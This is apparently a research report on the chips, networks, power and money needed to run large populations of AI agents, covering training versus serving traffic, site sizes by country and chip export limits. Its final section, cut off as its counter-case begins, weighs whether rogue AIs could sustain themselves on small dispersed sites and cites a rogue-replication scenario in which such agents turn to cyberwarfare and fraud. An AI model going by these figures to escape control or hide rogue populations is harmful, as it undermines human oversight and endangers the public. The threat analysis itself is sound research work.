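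The conversions treat one fast agent and many slow ones as equal, although they are useful for different things. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, or 500 words a second. By Epoch AI's measure, this would equal 240 million workers. A million fast copies could finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner than 240 million people, because each step has to wait for the one before. Their speed would help little with an experiment that takes a week to run. Amodei, who expects AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, says the response time of the physical world and of other software may limit this speed. Running many agents is cheapest at around 20 tokens a second each, but this gives up much of the speed advantage.

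Finally, doubling the number of agents may not double their output. Epoch AI assumes that it does in its analysis of why models that are trained once and run many times could speed up economic growth. But Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed among Epoch AI's economic research, that the difficulty of dividing work and combining the results could hold back even millions of virtual researchers. AI agents have some advantages over human organisations, since they need no hiring and can copy a successful method at once. Agents running thousands of separate online businesses would need little coordination, but agents trying to design a better AI model would need much more, and their output could fall far short of what the same number of human-equivalent workers suggests.

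## Comparing the networks that training and serving need

In a standard training run, all the accelerators exchange data every few seconds, and none of them can start the next step until the exchange is complete. Accelerators that serve agents exchange data only within their own replica. Training hardware therefore has to be close together or joined by very fast links, while serving hardware can be spread out.

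Engineers usually give network speeds in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a 10 Gbit/s link carries 1.25 GB a second.

### What crosses the network during training

A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. *ZipCCL* (2026), a paper on compressing training traffic, defines the main methods. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta arranged these methods on the network where it trained Llama 4.

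| Method | What each GPU holds | What it sends | Where the traffic goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each weight matrix | Partial results, in every layer | Over the fastest links, between neighbouring GPUs |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Each token's intermediate numbers, out to the experts and back | Mostly between nearby GPUs |
| Pipeline parallelism | A block of consecutive layers | The output of its last layer | Between racks, sometimes between zones of a building |
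| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, or its share of one | Gradients for every parameter it holds | Across the whole cluster |

Gradients are the corrections that training calculates, one for each parameter. In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes different text and so computes different gradients. The copies have to average these gradients before updating their weights, or their weights would diverge.

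For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gradients take up 3.2 TB at 2 bytes each. If 10,000 H100s train this model on 50 million tokens per step, with 49 billion active parameters, the arithmetic for each step takes about 3.7 seconds. If each copy of the model occupies 1,024 GPUs, each GPU holds about 3.1 GB of gradients. Each GPU sends roughly twice that amount per step, once to add up the gradients and once to distribute the result. This takes 0.06 seconds at 800 Gbit/s per GPU but 5 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. Developers try to overlap the exchange with the arithmetic, but at the slower speed the GPUs would still be idle at least a quarter of the time.

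The problem is much worse if half the GPUs are at another site and the only connection is a 10 Gbit/s link. Each site can add up its own gradients first, but it still has to send 3.2 TB to the other, so the GPUs would work for 3.7 seconds and then wait 43 minutes. A run on 30 trillion tokens has 600,000 steps of this size and would take 49 years.

The two sites would need a link of about 7 Tbit/s to keep up with the computation. That is far beyond an ordinary internet connection, but a company with its own fibre between campuses could provide it. This helps explain how Google trained Gemini across several data centres. Developers can also spread training over several sites with methods that exchange updates less often.

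Faster links help less once most communication already happens while the GPUs are computing. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) simulated 256 GPUs training a DeepSeek model. When fast links connected GPUs in groups of four, with 200 Gbit/s links between groups, 53% of the communication time overlapped with computation. Groups of 32 with 400 Gbit/s links between them raised this to 79%, but groups of 128 with 800 Gbit/s links raised it only to 81%.

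### Networks for 100,000 GPUs

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the network that OpenAI and Microsoft use to train frontier models. The design splits each GPU's 800 Gbit/s connection into eight 100 Gbit/s links, each leading to a separate parallel network. A switch can then connect 512 of these slower links instead of 64 fast ones, so two layers of switches can connect about 131,000 GPUs, compared with only about 65,000 in a conventional three-layer design.

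Much of the engineering aims to prevent delays, because every GPU has to wait for the slowest transfer. During one training run on 50,000 GPUs, with four GPUs per server, a faulty optical transceiver (the part that turns electrical signals into light) briefly interrupted the links to three of the roughly 12,500 servers. The whole job lost about 25% of its speed for a minute. On earlier networks, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), a failed link between a GPU and its first switch used to crash the job.

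Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs fills several neighbouring buildings. The links between buildings can carry only about 36% of the traffic the GPUs could send at full speed, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack. Si and colleagues report that training slows significantly if tensor parallelism, which requires communication in every layer, runs across buildings. Even data parallelism across buildings slowed training until Meta rewrote its communication software.

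### What crosses the network during serving

Serving doesn't change the model's weights, so replicas have no gradients to exchange. Each replica can answer its agents' requests without data from the others, and a network failure that cuts off one replica doesn't slow the rest.

Within a replica, however, traffic is heavy. With expert parallelism, the GPUs share out the experts in each layer. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 256 experts per layer, so a replica spread over 32 GPUs puts eight on each. For every token, the following sequence repeats in each of the model's 43 layers:

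1. The GPU that handles the agent's context computes the attention step and selects six experts.
2. It sends the token's intermediate numbers to the GPUs that hold those experts.
3. Those GPUs do their part of the arithmetic and return the results, which the first GPU combines.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each pairing of a token with an expert moves 3 bytes for every number in the model's width. V4 Flash is 4,096 numbers wide and uses 6 experts per token in each of its 43 layers. Each token therefore generates up to 3 × 4,096 × 6 × 43 bytes, or about 3.2 MB, of traffic between GPUs, compared with about 4 bytes for the token's text.

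A GPU serving 57.5 agents at 20 tokens a second would generate only about 3.7 GB/s of this traffic during decode. Prefill needs more because the GPUs process many tokens at once. DeepSeek calculates that for V4 Pro each GB/s of network speed can hide the communication for 6.1 trillion FLOP/s of arithmetic, so an H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 65 GB/s. NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, is far faster than that. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) lists it at 900 GB/s in the H100 generation and 1.8 TB/s in the next. The paper lists InfiniBand, a common network between servers, at 50 GB/s, which is slightly less than DeepSeek's rule requires.

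*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) reports a less favourable result. In its simulations of V4 Flash, communication took up 95.6% of the total time on average. But the computing and communication times add up exactly to the total, which suggests that the simulations did not overlap the two as DeepSeek does. The average also covers 192 configurations, the slowest of which took about 20 times as long as the fastest. The result is therefore better evidence that a poor layout causes long delays than that every replica needs a faster network.

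Distance is a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Light in fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to make a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart. If one replica's GPUs were split between two such sites, waiting for 43 round trips per token would limit each agent to about two tokens a second. Pipeline parallelism would avoid most of this delay by running the first half of the layers at one site and the second half at the other, so that each token needed only one round trip. A replica could therefore run across two sites, but keeping it at one is much simpler.

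### Moving caches between prefill and decode machines

Large operators often run prefill and decode on separate machines, so the KV cache has to cross the network after each prefill. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) found that existing data-centre networks are fast enough for this. Whether the two phases can run at different sites depends on the model's attention design.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how quickly a server of eight H200s produces cache data from a 32,000-token input. MiniMax-M2.5, which uses conventional attention, produced 60 Gbit/s. An internal Moonshot model with a trillion parameters produced 3.2 Gbit/s, because most of its layers keep a fixed-size summary, as K3's do.

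The researchers then modelled a system with 32 H200s for long prefills at one site and 64 H20s, which are less powerful Nvidia chips, at another. Only requests with more than about 19,000 uncached tokens went to the H200s. Transfers between the sites used 13 Gbit/s of a 100 Gbit/s link, and the system handled 54% more requests than 96 H20s in one cluster. At equal cost, the gain was about 15%. These figures are calculations from measured speeds, not results from a complete system under real traffic.

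*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a link of only 25 Gbit/s. Moving prefill from specialised Groq chips to Nvidia A100s saved at least 2 milliseconds per input token, while sending the cache back took at most 0.21 milliseconds. Smaller caches don't remove the problem entirely because, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference*, they also let a system handle more requests, which adds traffic. An operator with slow links can avoid these transfers by running both phases on the same server.

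### Whether serving needs rack-scale links

NVIDIA attributes the GB300 rack's lead over the H200 in AgentPerf partly to NVLink, which lets software spread the model's experts over all 72 GPUs. The rack also supports nearly three times as many agents per megawatt as B300 servers, which is better evidence that NVLink helps, because the chips are similar. The links therefore probably save a good deal of power when serving a model as large as V4 Pro.

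The fast group may not need all 72 GPUs. In AgentX, Quilici and colleagues describe competitive GB300 setups that spread decode over 16 or 32 GPUs. Smaller groups of linked servers might therefore get some of the same benefit.

For the smaller MiniMax M3, single servers beat the racks on output per dollar, and the best setup split the model between just two B300s. Together, these two GPUs have 576 GB of memory, enough to hold M3's 432 billion parameters even at 8 bits each, so the model didn't need to be split across more GPUs.

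SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* attributes this result to the racks' software, which it expects Nvidia to improve, and says the result "is not about the fabric", meaning the links between GPUs. The comparison is per dollar, and racks cost more, so it doesn't show that servers use less power.

Rack-scale links are therefore useful but not necessary. Compared with a rack, B300 servers might need about three times as much accelerator power to run V4 Pro, but perhaps no more to run a model the size of M3.

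### Traffic between a site and the outside world

At 4 bytes per token and 30 tokens a second, an agent writes 120 bytes of text a second. A million agents together write 120 MB a second, which needs a connection of about 1 Gbit/s. The 800 Gbit/s connection of a single GPU in OpenAI's training network could carry the text of more than 800 million agents.

The traffic from resending agents' histories would probably be much larger. A harness, the separate program that runs an agent's tools, usually resends the agent's history at every turn. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded, the median request contained 142,000 tokens, or about 570 KB of text, and the median reply contained 444 tokens. At 30 tokens a second, with the median pause of 3.84 seconds between turns, each turn would take about 19 seconds. If the harnesses were at a different site from the GPUs, a million agents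 would need roughly 240 Gbit/s between the sites. The operator could avoid nearly all of this traffic by running the harnesses beside the GPUs or by sending only the new text.

Web browsing is harder to avoid. If each agent loaded one 3 MB page a minute, a figure chosen for illustration, a million agents would need 400 Gbit/s. If the agents ran at 100 sites, with 10,000 at each, each site would need 4 Gbit/s. Downloading videos or large datasets would take more bandwidth, and loading only the text of pages would take far less.

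Each site also needs a copy of the weights. At 10 Gbit/s, 0.8 TB takes about 11 minutes to copy, and Kimi K3's file of about 1.56 TB takes 21. Even a 1 Gbit/s connection could deliver 0.8 TB in under two hours. If every site that had the weights sent them to one new site in each round, ten rounds at 10 Gbit/s would supply 1,024 sites with a 0.8 TB copy in under two hours. A site needs this transfer only once for each version of the model, whereas training on two sites over the same link would need a 43-minute transfer at every step.

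### The costs of splitting a population

A population of agents can therefore run at many small sites, provided each site has at least one full replica and a good internet connection. The operator would give up some speed and efficiency.

Distance between sites would barely slow agents that cooperate by exchanging text or files. A message might take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to reach another continent, while a typical turn in AgentPerf takes 8.5 to 18.5 seconds.

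Losing shared caches is a bigger drawback of spreading agents across sites. At one site, agents that start from the same instructions or body of code can reuse a single cache. Every additional site has to process that text again. An agent also has to return to the site that holds its own cache, or the operator has to move or rebuild the cache. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) puts the cache for a model like DeepSeek V3.2 at 70 KB per token. For an agent with 88,000 tokens of context, that is 6.2 GB, which takes 5 seconds to move at 10 Gbit/s. V4 Pro's cache for the same context is only about 0.44 GB and takes a third of a second to move, while rebuilding it from the text would take eight H200s nearly 3 seconds.

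Keeping agents with their caches is difficult even inside one data centre. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) modelled a system that always returned a session to the same decode machine, yet the cache was still missing from that machine's memory on 7.6% of turns. In one AgentX test of M3, each of four GPUs had its own cache, and the system often routed sessions to the wrong GPU. It reused only 28.8% of the input when 96% was possible, and its output was 40% lower than that of a simpler setup.

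Small sites are also harder to keep fully busy. Suppose each agent independently needs the GPUs half the time. At a site with 100 agents, the number needing them would often vary by 20% around the average of 50. At a site with 10,000 agents, it would usually stay within 2% of the average. The small site must either keep a larger share of its capacity idle or make agents wait at busy times. Agents that start several sub-agents at once would make the peaks higher. An operator without customers could tolerate the waiting and fill quiet periods with work that has no deadline.

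## Sizing sites for agent populations and finding who could host them

At the AgentPerf rate of 57.5 agents per GB300, one million agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro need about 17,400 chips and at least 35 MW, the power used by a medium-sized data centre. On H200s, at 1.4 agents per chip, they need about 714,000 chips and a gigawatt, as much power as the largest AI campuses use. Who could host them therefore depends heavily on who can get recent chips.

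### Chips and power for five populations

The table assumes 2–3 kilowatts of facility power per GB300 and 1.4–1.9 kilowatts per H200, depending on the building. The last column is for a model that takes five times as much compute to serve. V4 Pro itself takes about that much when each agent has half a million tokens of context.

| Agents | GB300s | Power with GB300s | H200s | Power with H200s | GB300s and power at five times the cost |
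|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 35–52 kW | 710 | 1.0–1.3 MW | 87 chips, 170–260 kW |
| 100,000 | 1,740 | 3.5–5.2 MW | 71,400 | 100–130 MW | 8,700 chips, 17–26 MW |
| 1 million | 17,400 | 35–52 MW | 714,000 | 1.0–1.3 GW | 87,000 chips, 170–260 MW |
| 10 million | 174,000 | 350–520 MW | 7.1 million | 10–13 GW | 870,000 chips, 1.7–2.6 GW |
| 100 million | 1.74 million | 3.5–5.2 GW | 71 million | 100–130 GW | 8.7 million chips, 17–26 GW |

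A gigawatt of GB300s serves roughly 29 million agents at 2 kilowatts per chip, or 19 million at 3.

The estimate in the first row is too low for someone who buys ordinary servers. Eighteen GB300s are a quarter of a rack, and they serve so many agents partly because the rack links 72 chips. B300 servers support about 20 agents per chip in the same benchmark, so 1,000 agents would need seven servers and about 170 kilowatts.

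The figures in the H200 columns are probably too high, because nobody had tuned the software for that test. If better software let each server run the 115 agents that its memory can hold, instead of 11, a million agents would need about 70,000 H200s and 100–130 MW rather than a gigawatt. That is still two to four times the power that GB300s would need.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal research platform. If each agent uses as much compute as a benchmark agent, they need about 520 GB300s, or just over seven racks, and 1.0–1.6 MW. If each uses five times as much, they need 2,600 GB300s and 5–8 MW. These figures exclude Anthropic's other platforms, all its customers, and the hardware for any experiments the agents start, which could easily exceed the hardware for the agents themselves.

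### The price of a million agents

According to Quartz, the French company Mistral borrowed $830 million to fund a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, with 13,800 GB300s and a capacity of 44 MW. That is 3.2 kilowatts per chip, slightly above the top of the range in the table, so someone planning a real site should use the higher power figures.

The loan comes to about $60,000 per chip. At that price, the hardware for a million agents would cost about $1.05 billion, or roughly $1,000 per agent, and one rack serving 4,100 agents would cost $4.3 million. This price is rough because the loan may not cover the whole project and may pay for things other than chips.

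Older chips are cheaper than newer ones, but the chips needed for each agent cost far more in total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware at xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, mostly H100s, or $35,000 each. At that price, the 714,000 H200s needed for a million agents would cost $25 billion. Even if better software reduced the number needed to 70,000, the chips would cost about $2.4 billion. Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true value. Second-hand chips could be much cheaper.

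At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity to run the GB300 site at full power would cost $31–46 million a year. Five years of electricity would cost less than a quarter as much as the chips, so even a host with expensive power would save money by buying the most efficient chips it could get.

### Computing capacity by country

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from public sources. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the dataset's total performance and China about 15%. The systems in the dataset were equivalent to 850,000 H100s in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. China looks weaker in H100-equivalents because that measure rates chips on their speed at the lowest precision they support, which counts against chips without 8-bit arithmetic.

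The dataset covers only 10–20% of capacity, so Pilz and colleagues think each country's true total was probably 5 to 10 times the dataset's figure. For the European Union, that would be 250,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips served agents only as well as the H200s in AgentPerf, the EU could have run 350,000 to 700,000 agents in early 2025. Mistral's 13,800 GB300s could run about 790,000 agents.

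Coverage also varies by owner. The dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers governments better than companies. Pilz and colleagues believe the split between countries is still fairly reliable because they could check it against other data.

The dataset leaves out small sites by design, which is a more serious problem for sizing agent populations. A system needed at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time to qualify, which in March 2025 meant about 2,000 H100s, or roughly 3 MW. At Colossus 2's 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a GB300 that draws 2 kilowatts counts as about 2.4 H100s. A cluster large enough for Anthropic's 30,000 agents would be equivalent to only about 1,250 H100s, too small to have been included.

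Surveys of cloud companies cover smaller installations, but they count locations rather than chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes the Oxford study that found AI accelerators in 33 countries. The researchers examined 225 cloud regions, each a cluster of large, connected data centres, and found accelerators in 132. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The nine countries with only inference chips could probably run small models, but their chips may lack the memory for a model as large as V4 Pro.

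A similar pilot study that the OECD ran in 2023 found 13 member countries with cloud chips capable of training advanced models and four more with chips suitable only for running them. Neither survey covers private sites, so a country with no accelerators in its public cloud could still have some in company or government buildings.

Poorer countries have very little of this hardware. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers in June 2025. Pilz and colleagues caution that the list behind that figure depends on voluntary submissions. The list also includes machines for scientific work that would run language models poorly.

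### Countries with sites of each size

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. Most are in the United States. In September 2026, when it tracked 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The rest was at sites it did not list, many of them probably smaller.

The table gives examples of countries that have a site of each size or larger. It includes only a few well-documented cases, so the actual number of countries is higher, especially in the last two rows.

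| Site size | Countries with examples | Agents on GB300s at the stated size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | United States | 19–29 million |
| 100 MW | Also China and Malaysia, with the United Arab Emirates due to follow | 1.9–2.9 million |
| 10 MW | Also France, Indonesia and Portugal | 190,000–290,000 |
| 1 MW | Probably most of the 33 countries in the Oxford study | 19,000–29,000 |

Epoch AI gives the capacity of several of these sites in H100-equivalents but not in megawatts. The DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. It would need about 240 MW of IT power even if its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2. At the same efficiency, Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam, which had 84,000, would need about 70 MW. The Sines campus in Portugal, where the cloud company Nscale owns the chips, had 32,000 and would need about 27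 MW.

The largest planned site in the Gulf is Stargate UAE, where the Emirati company G42 owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December and 2 million by the start of 2028. The December capacity would need about 210 MW of IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency, and could serve about 6 million agents if the site used GB300s.

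Mistral's sites are closer to what a medium-sized country or a large company could build. W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes Bruyères-le-Châtel as a 40 MW training site and reports plans for a 10 MW inference site at Les Ulis, due to be fully operational in the third quarter of 2026. A 10 MW site full of GB300s could run at least 190,000 agents, more than six times the population on Anthropic's research platform. The total amount of hardware Mistral has is unclear, because NVIDIA describes Mistral's first deployment as 18,000 GB200 systems, which were already running in mid-2026.

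A population of 100,000 agents on GB300s therefore needs about half the power of Mistral's inference site, and a million agents need about as much as its training site. Ten million would need 350–520 MW at a single site, which few sites outside the United States can supply. A hundred million would need several campuses, or about a fifth of the power capacity of all 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. On H200s, at the measured rate, a hundred million agents would need at least five times the capacity of all 99 sites.

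The country where a site stands may not control it. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins suggest that governments can more easily impose rules on AI systems when the hardware is on their territory. But Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate 48% of data-centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment. The American government may therefore have legal power over many foreign sites through the companies that run them.

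### Why chips are harder to obtain than electricity

A million agents on GB300s use about as much electricity as 28,000 to 42,000 American homes. Epoch AI compares a site of just under 50 MW to a small city such as Albany, New York. Most countries supply power to many cities of that size. However, a new grid connection can take time, and a site with unreliable power would need its own generators. The operator could also split the agents between 100 sites, each with three racks drawing less than a megawatt in total.

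The largest training sites, by contrast, are most likely to be limited by power. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated past growth and found that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 GW of power. They expect companies to be able to get the chips and the money, but no existing industrial facility uses 9 GW. A site for a million agents needs less than a hundredth of that power, but it still needs 17,400 of the best chips.

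Companies cannot legally sell Nvidia's most capable accelerators in China, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Other buyers have to compete for a limited supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and gives growing demand from Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

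The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues against selling China H200s, which are older but still powerful chips. It calculates that three million of them would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. At the rate measured in AgentPerf's untuned test, three million H200s would serve 4.2 million agents, as many as about 73,000 GB300s. If tuned software let each server use all its memory, the same H200s could serve about 43 million, so the effect of these sales on agent populations depends as much on software as on the number of chips.

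A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on China's own production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by then, up from nearly three times. Multiplying the 2028 figures, Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

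The difference should be smaller for running agents, because generating text depends more on how fast a chip reads memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. In July 2025, Epoch AI found that Nvidia's B200 could read its memory almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, and that Chinese chips had improved on this measure by about 24% a year since 2017. So a country with weaker chips is likely to be further behind in training models than in running agents.

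Chip controls also do not limit where users can be. Pilz and colleagues note that many of the systems they list are available remotely through cloud services. A customer can rent a server abroad without importing a chip, unless the cloud company or a government prevents it.

### Running agents on weaker chips at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, is an example of what a country can build without Nvidia's best chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capital cost at $6.4 billion, its computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its IT power at 170 MW. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the campus contains about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.

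Epoch AI used satellite images to count and measure the fans on the site's cooling equipment, then estimated how much heat the buildings could remove and therefore how much power they could use. It checked this estimate against the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). It estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation.

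Construction began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, with 42 MW of IT power and 19,000 H100-equivalents. Mistral's training site has a similar power capacity, 44 MW, but its 13,800 GB300s amount to about 33,000 H100-equivalents. The difference in computing capacity per megawatt may be even larger, because Mistral's 44 MW may include cooling. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as the chips a Chinese site would use, so a Chinese site with the same power would have 40% of the computing capacity.

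Chinese capacity is probably also much more expensive for the computing power it provides. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Another site in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may use, cost about $68,000, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Mistral's loan comes to about $25,000 per H100-equivalent, though it may not cover all of Mistral's costs.

The number of agents Horinger could run is very uncertain, because AgentPerf's launch results covered only Nvidia and AMD chips, not the Ascend chips at Horinger. The site could run about 160,000 agents at the H200's rate of 1.4 per chip, or 1.9 million if it served as many per H100-equivalent as a GB300. Better software would bring the number closer to 1.9 million, but Ascend chips are unlikely to match the GB300 soon.

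In early November 2026, Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2 has since grown, and Horinger now has 5.5% of its capacity, a large disadvantage for training a frontier model. But even by the lowest estimate, Horinger could run five times as many agents as there are on Anthropic's research platform.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to use weaker chips in this way. TechNode (2026) reports that the company wants at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. It intends to run its models on them and has no current plans to use them for training. The reports come from unnamed people familiar with the project, and Huawei may not be able to produce the chips on time.

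### Capacity outside the frontier laboratories

A host that already has chips or can rent them does not have to build a new site. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%, and the frontier laboratories within Google and Meta used about another 15%. So more than half was probably used elsewhere, for example to run open-weight models, recommend videos and advertisements, generate images or control robots.

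Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running. A million agents on GB300s would need 42,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.26% of those running. Ten million would need 2.6%, and a hundred million would need 26%. If each agent needed five times as much hardware, a hundred million would need more than all the AI chips then in operation.

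These percentages are low because they assume that all the chips perform like GB300s in racks, but much of the world's stock is older. At the H200's measured rate, a million agents would use about 4.5% of the world's capacity.

Most of the capacity outside the frontier laboratories still belongs to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Thousands of customers may use those chips, but the five owners can see what each customer rents and can turn it off. The other 29% would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, enough to run 6.5 million agents at the H200's measured rate, or about 110 million if all of it performed like GB300s.

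The share of the world's capacity outside the leading laboratories may shrink. Epoch AI describes a simple scenario in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of that capacity and quadruple theirs every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Even so, the capacity they do not use would grow about twelvefold in the first two and a half years, because the world total would be 16 times larger.

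### How the table will change

Pilz and colleagues found that the computation AI supercomputers do per watt grew by 34% a year from 2019 to 2025, almost entirely because of better chips. If agents per megawatt improve at the same rate, the power needed for a million V4 Pro agents will fall by about a quarter each year. It could fall faster at first, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks will probably serve about twice as many slow agents per megawatt as GB300 racks. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 30% a year. At that rate, the price of the hardware would fall from $1.05 billion to about $620 million after two years.

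Better models could reduce these needs much more. If hardware needs fell as fast as the price of a given level of AI performance, about 13-fold a year, a site for a million agents as capable as today's would need 3–4 MW after one year. That is probably too optimistic, because competition and lower profit margins can reduce prices without reducing the hardware needed.

Agents that always run the year's best model could need more power over time. If developers divided the fivefold annual growth in training compute equally between larger models and more training data, the number of active parameters would grow 2.2-fold a year. Even with more efficient chips, each agent would need about 1.67 times as much power each year as the year before.

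The table compares these trends with the largest training run, assuming that its power grows 2.6-fold a year, the middle of EPRI's forecast.

| Power needed | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million agents on V4 Pro | 35–52 MW | 26–39 MW | 19–29 MW |
| A million agents on a model that grows 2.2-fold a year | 35–52 MW | 58–87 MW | 97–145 MW |
| Largest training run | 0.4–0.8 GW | 1.0–2.1 GW | 2.7–5.4 GW |

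The second row starts from V4 Pro, so it understates the power needed for closed models that already take more power to serve. A higher starting point would not change the growth rates, so training power would still grow about one and a half times as fast as the power needed for a million agents on the newest models. Over two years, the largest training run would go from using roughly 8–23 times the power of the million-agent site to 19–56 times.

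## Judging whether a rogue AI could do without a training-scale campus

A million agents on GB300 racks need far less power than the largest training run, so a rogue AI could run that many without a training-scale campus. But a million agents may be far too few for some purposes, and an AI trying to build a better version of itself would also have to do some training.

### The case that modest sites are enough

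A rogue AI would not need to repeat the training run or the experiments behind it, because someone else has already paid for them. Agents share replicas (running copies of the model), so each additional agent needs little extra hardware. Replicas exchange no data with one another, so they can run in separate buildings.

In November 2024, METR analysed whether rogue AIs could build up a large population. It found no decisive barrier to a population doing the work of thousands or even millions of people, though this doesn't imply that such a population is likely. The hardware estimates are consistent with this finding. At 5 to 110 human-equivalent workers per GB300, a thousand workers need 9 to 200 chips and 18–600 kilowatts. A million need 18–600 megawatts, and only the top of that range reaches the scale of a frontier training run.

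Developers are already looking for small sites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, which relies on CNBC's unnamed sources, describes talks about existing buildings with 20–30 MW of capacity in Britain, the Nordic countries and the United States. These sites would supplement the companies' gigawatt campuses, which take years to build, and several smaller clusters could serve customers in the meantime. One such building filled with GB300s could serve roughly 400,000 to 900,000 agents.

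The running costs are also low. Hardware at $1,000 per agent, spread over an assumed four years, comes to $250 a year, and electricity adds $31–46. Each agent would therefore have to earn just under $300 a year to cover these costs. The $1,000 is a rough figure, and the estimate leaves out the building, the staff and the ordinary processors that run the agents' tools. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be far below a human salary.

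### The rogue replication timeline

Alvin Ånestrand's rogue-replication version of *AI 2027*, published in May 2025, is a scenario supported by his own forecasts. In the scenario, a developer builds the first AI capable of sustaining itself, in early 2026. Rogue AIs appear about six months later, when someone releases the weights of a similar model, and there are about 100,000 instances by November 2026. In early 2027 a stronger and much larger model, Agent-2, leaks and replaces most of them. The total rises to about a million, then to 1.7 million by mid-2027.

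If these instances are agents sharing replicas of a model like V4 Pro, the population needs 3.5–5.2 MW in November 2026 and 60–90 MW by mid-2027. The most dangerous groups are the 20% of the first 100,000 instances that work on cyberwarfare and the 3% that have destructive goals. Those 23,000 agents would need only about 400 GB300s, or six racks drawing around a megawatt.

However, the scenario's rogue AIs have many different owners and goals, so they might not share hardware. If each instance ran V4 Pro on its own 15-kilowatt H200 server, 100,000 instances would need 1.5 GW. A million would need 15 GW, almost three quarters of the combined power of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. A million rogue AIs could run on modest sites only if most of them shared hardware.

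A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*'s rogue version argues that Agent-2 is too large for the population to exceed a few million agents. If serving Agent-2 took five times as much compute as serving V4 Pro, three million agents would need 525–780 MW, about as much as the largest training run of late 2026.

Real events partly match one of the scenario's early steps. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that K3 and another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success. This does not show that either model could sustain itself without a customer, which is harder than doing paid work for one.

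By early October 2026, no developer or government had publicly reported a self-sustaining group of rogue AIs close to the size the scenario has for November. A few hundred agents might escape notice, but tens of thousands committing fraud and attacking infrastructure probably would not. The scenario's timeline therefore looks too early, though its dates for 2027 are still to come.

### The case that they are not

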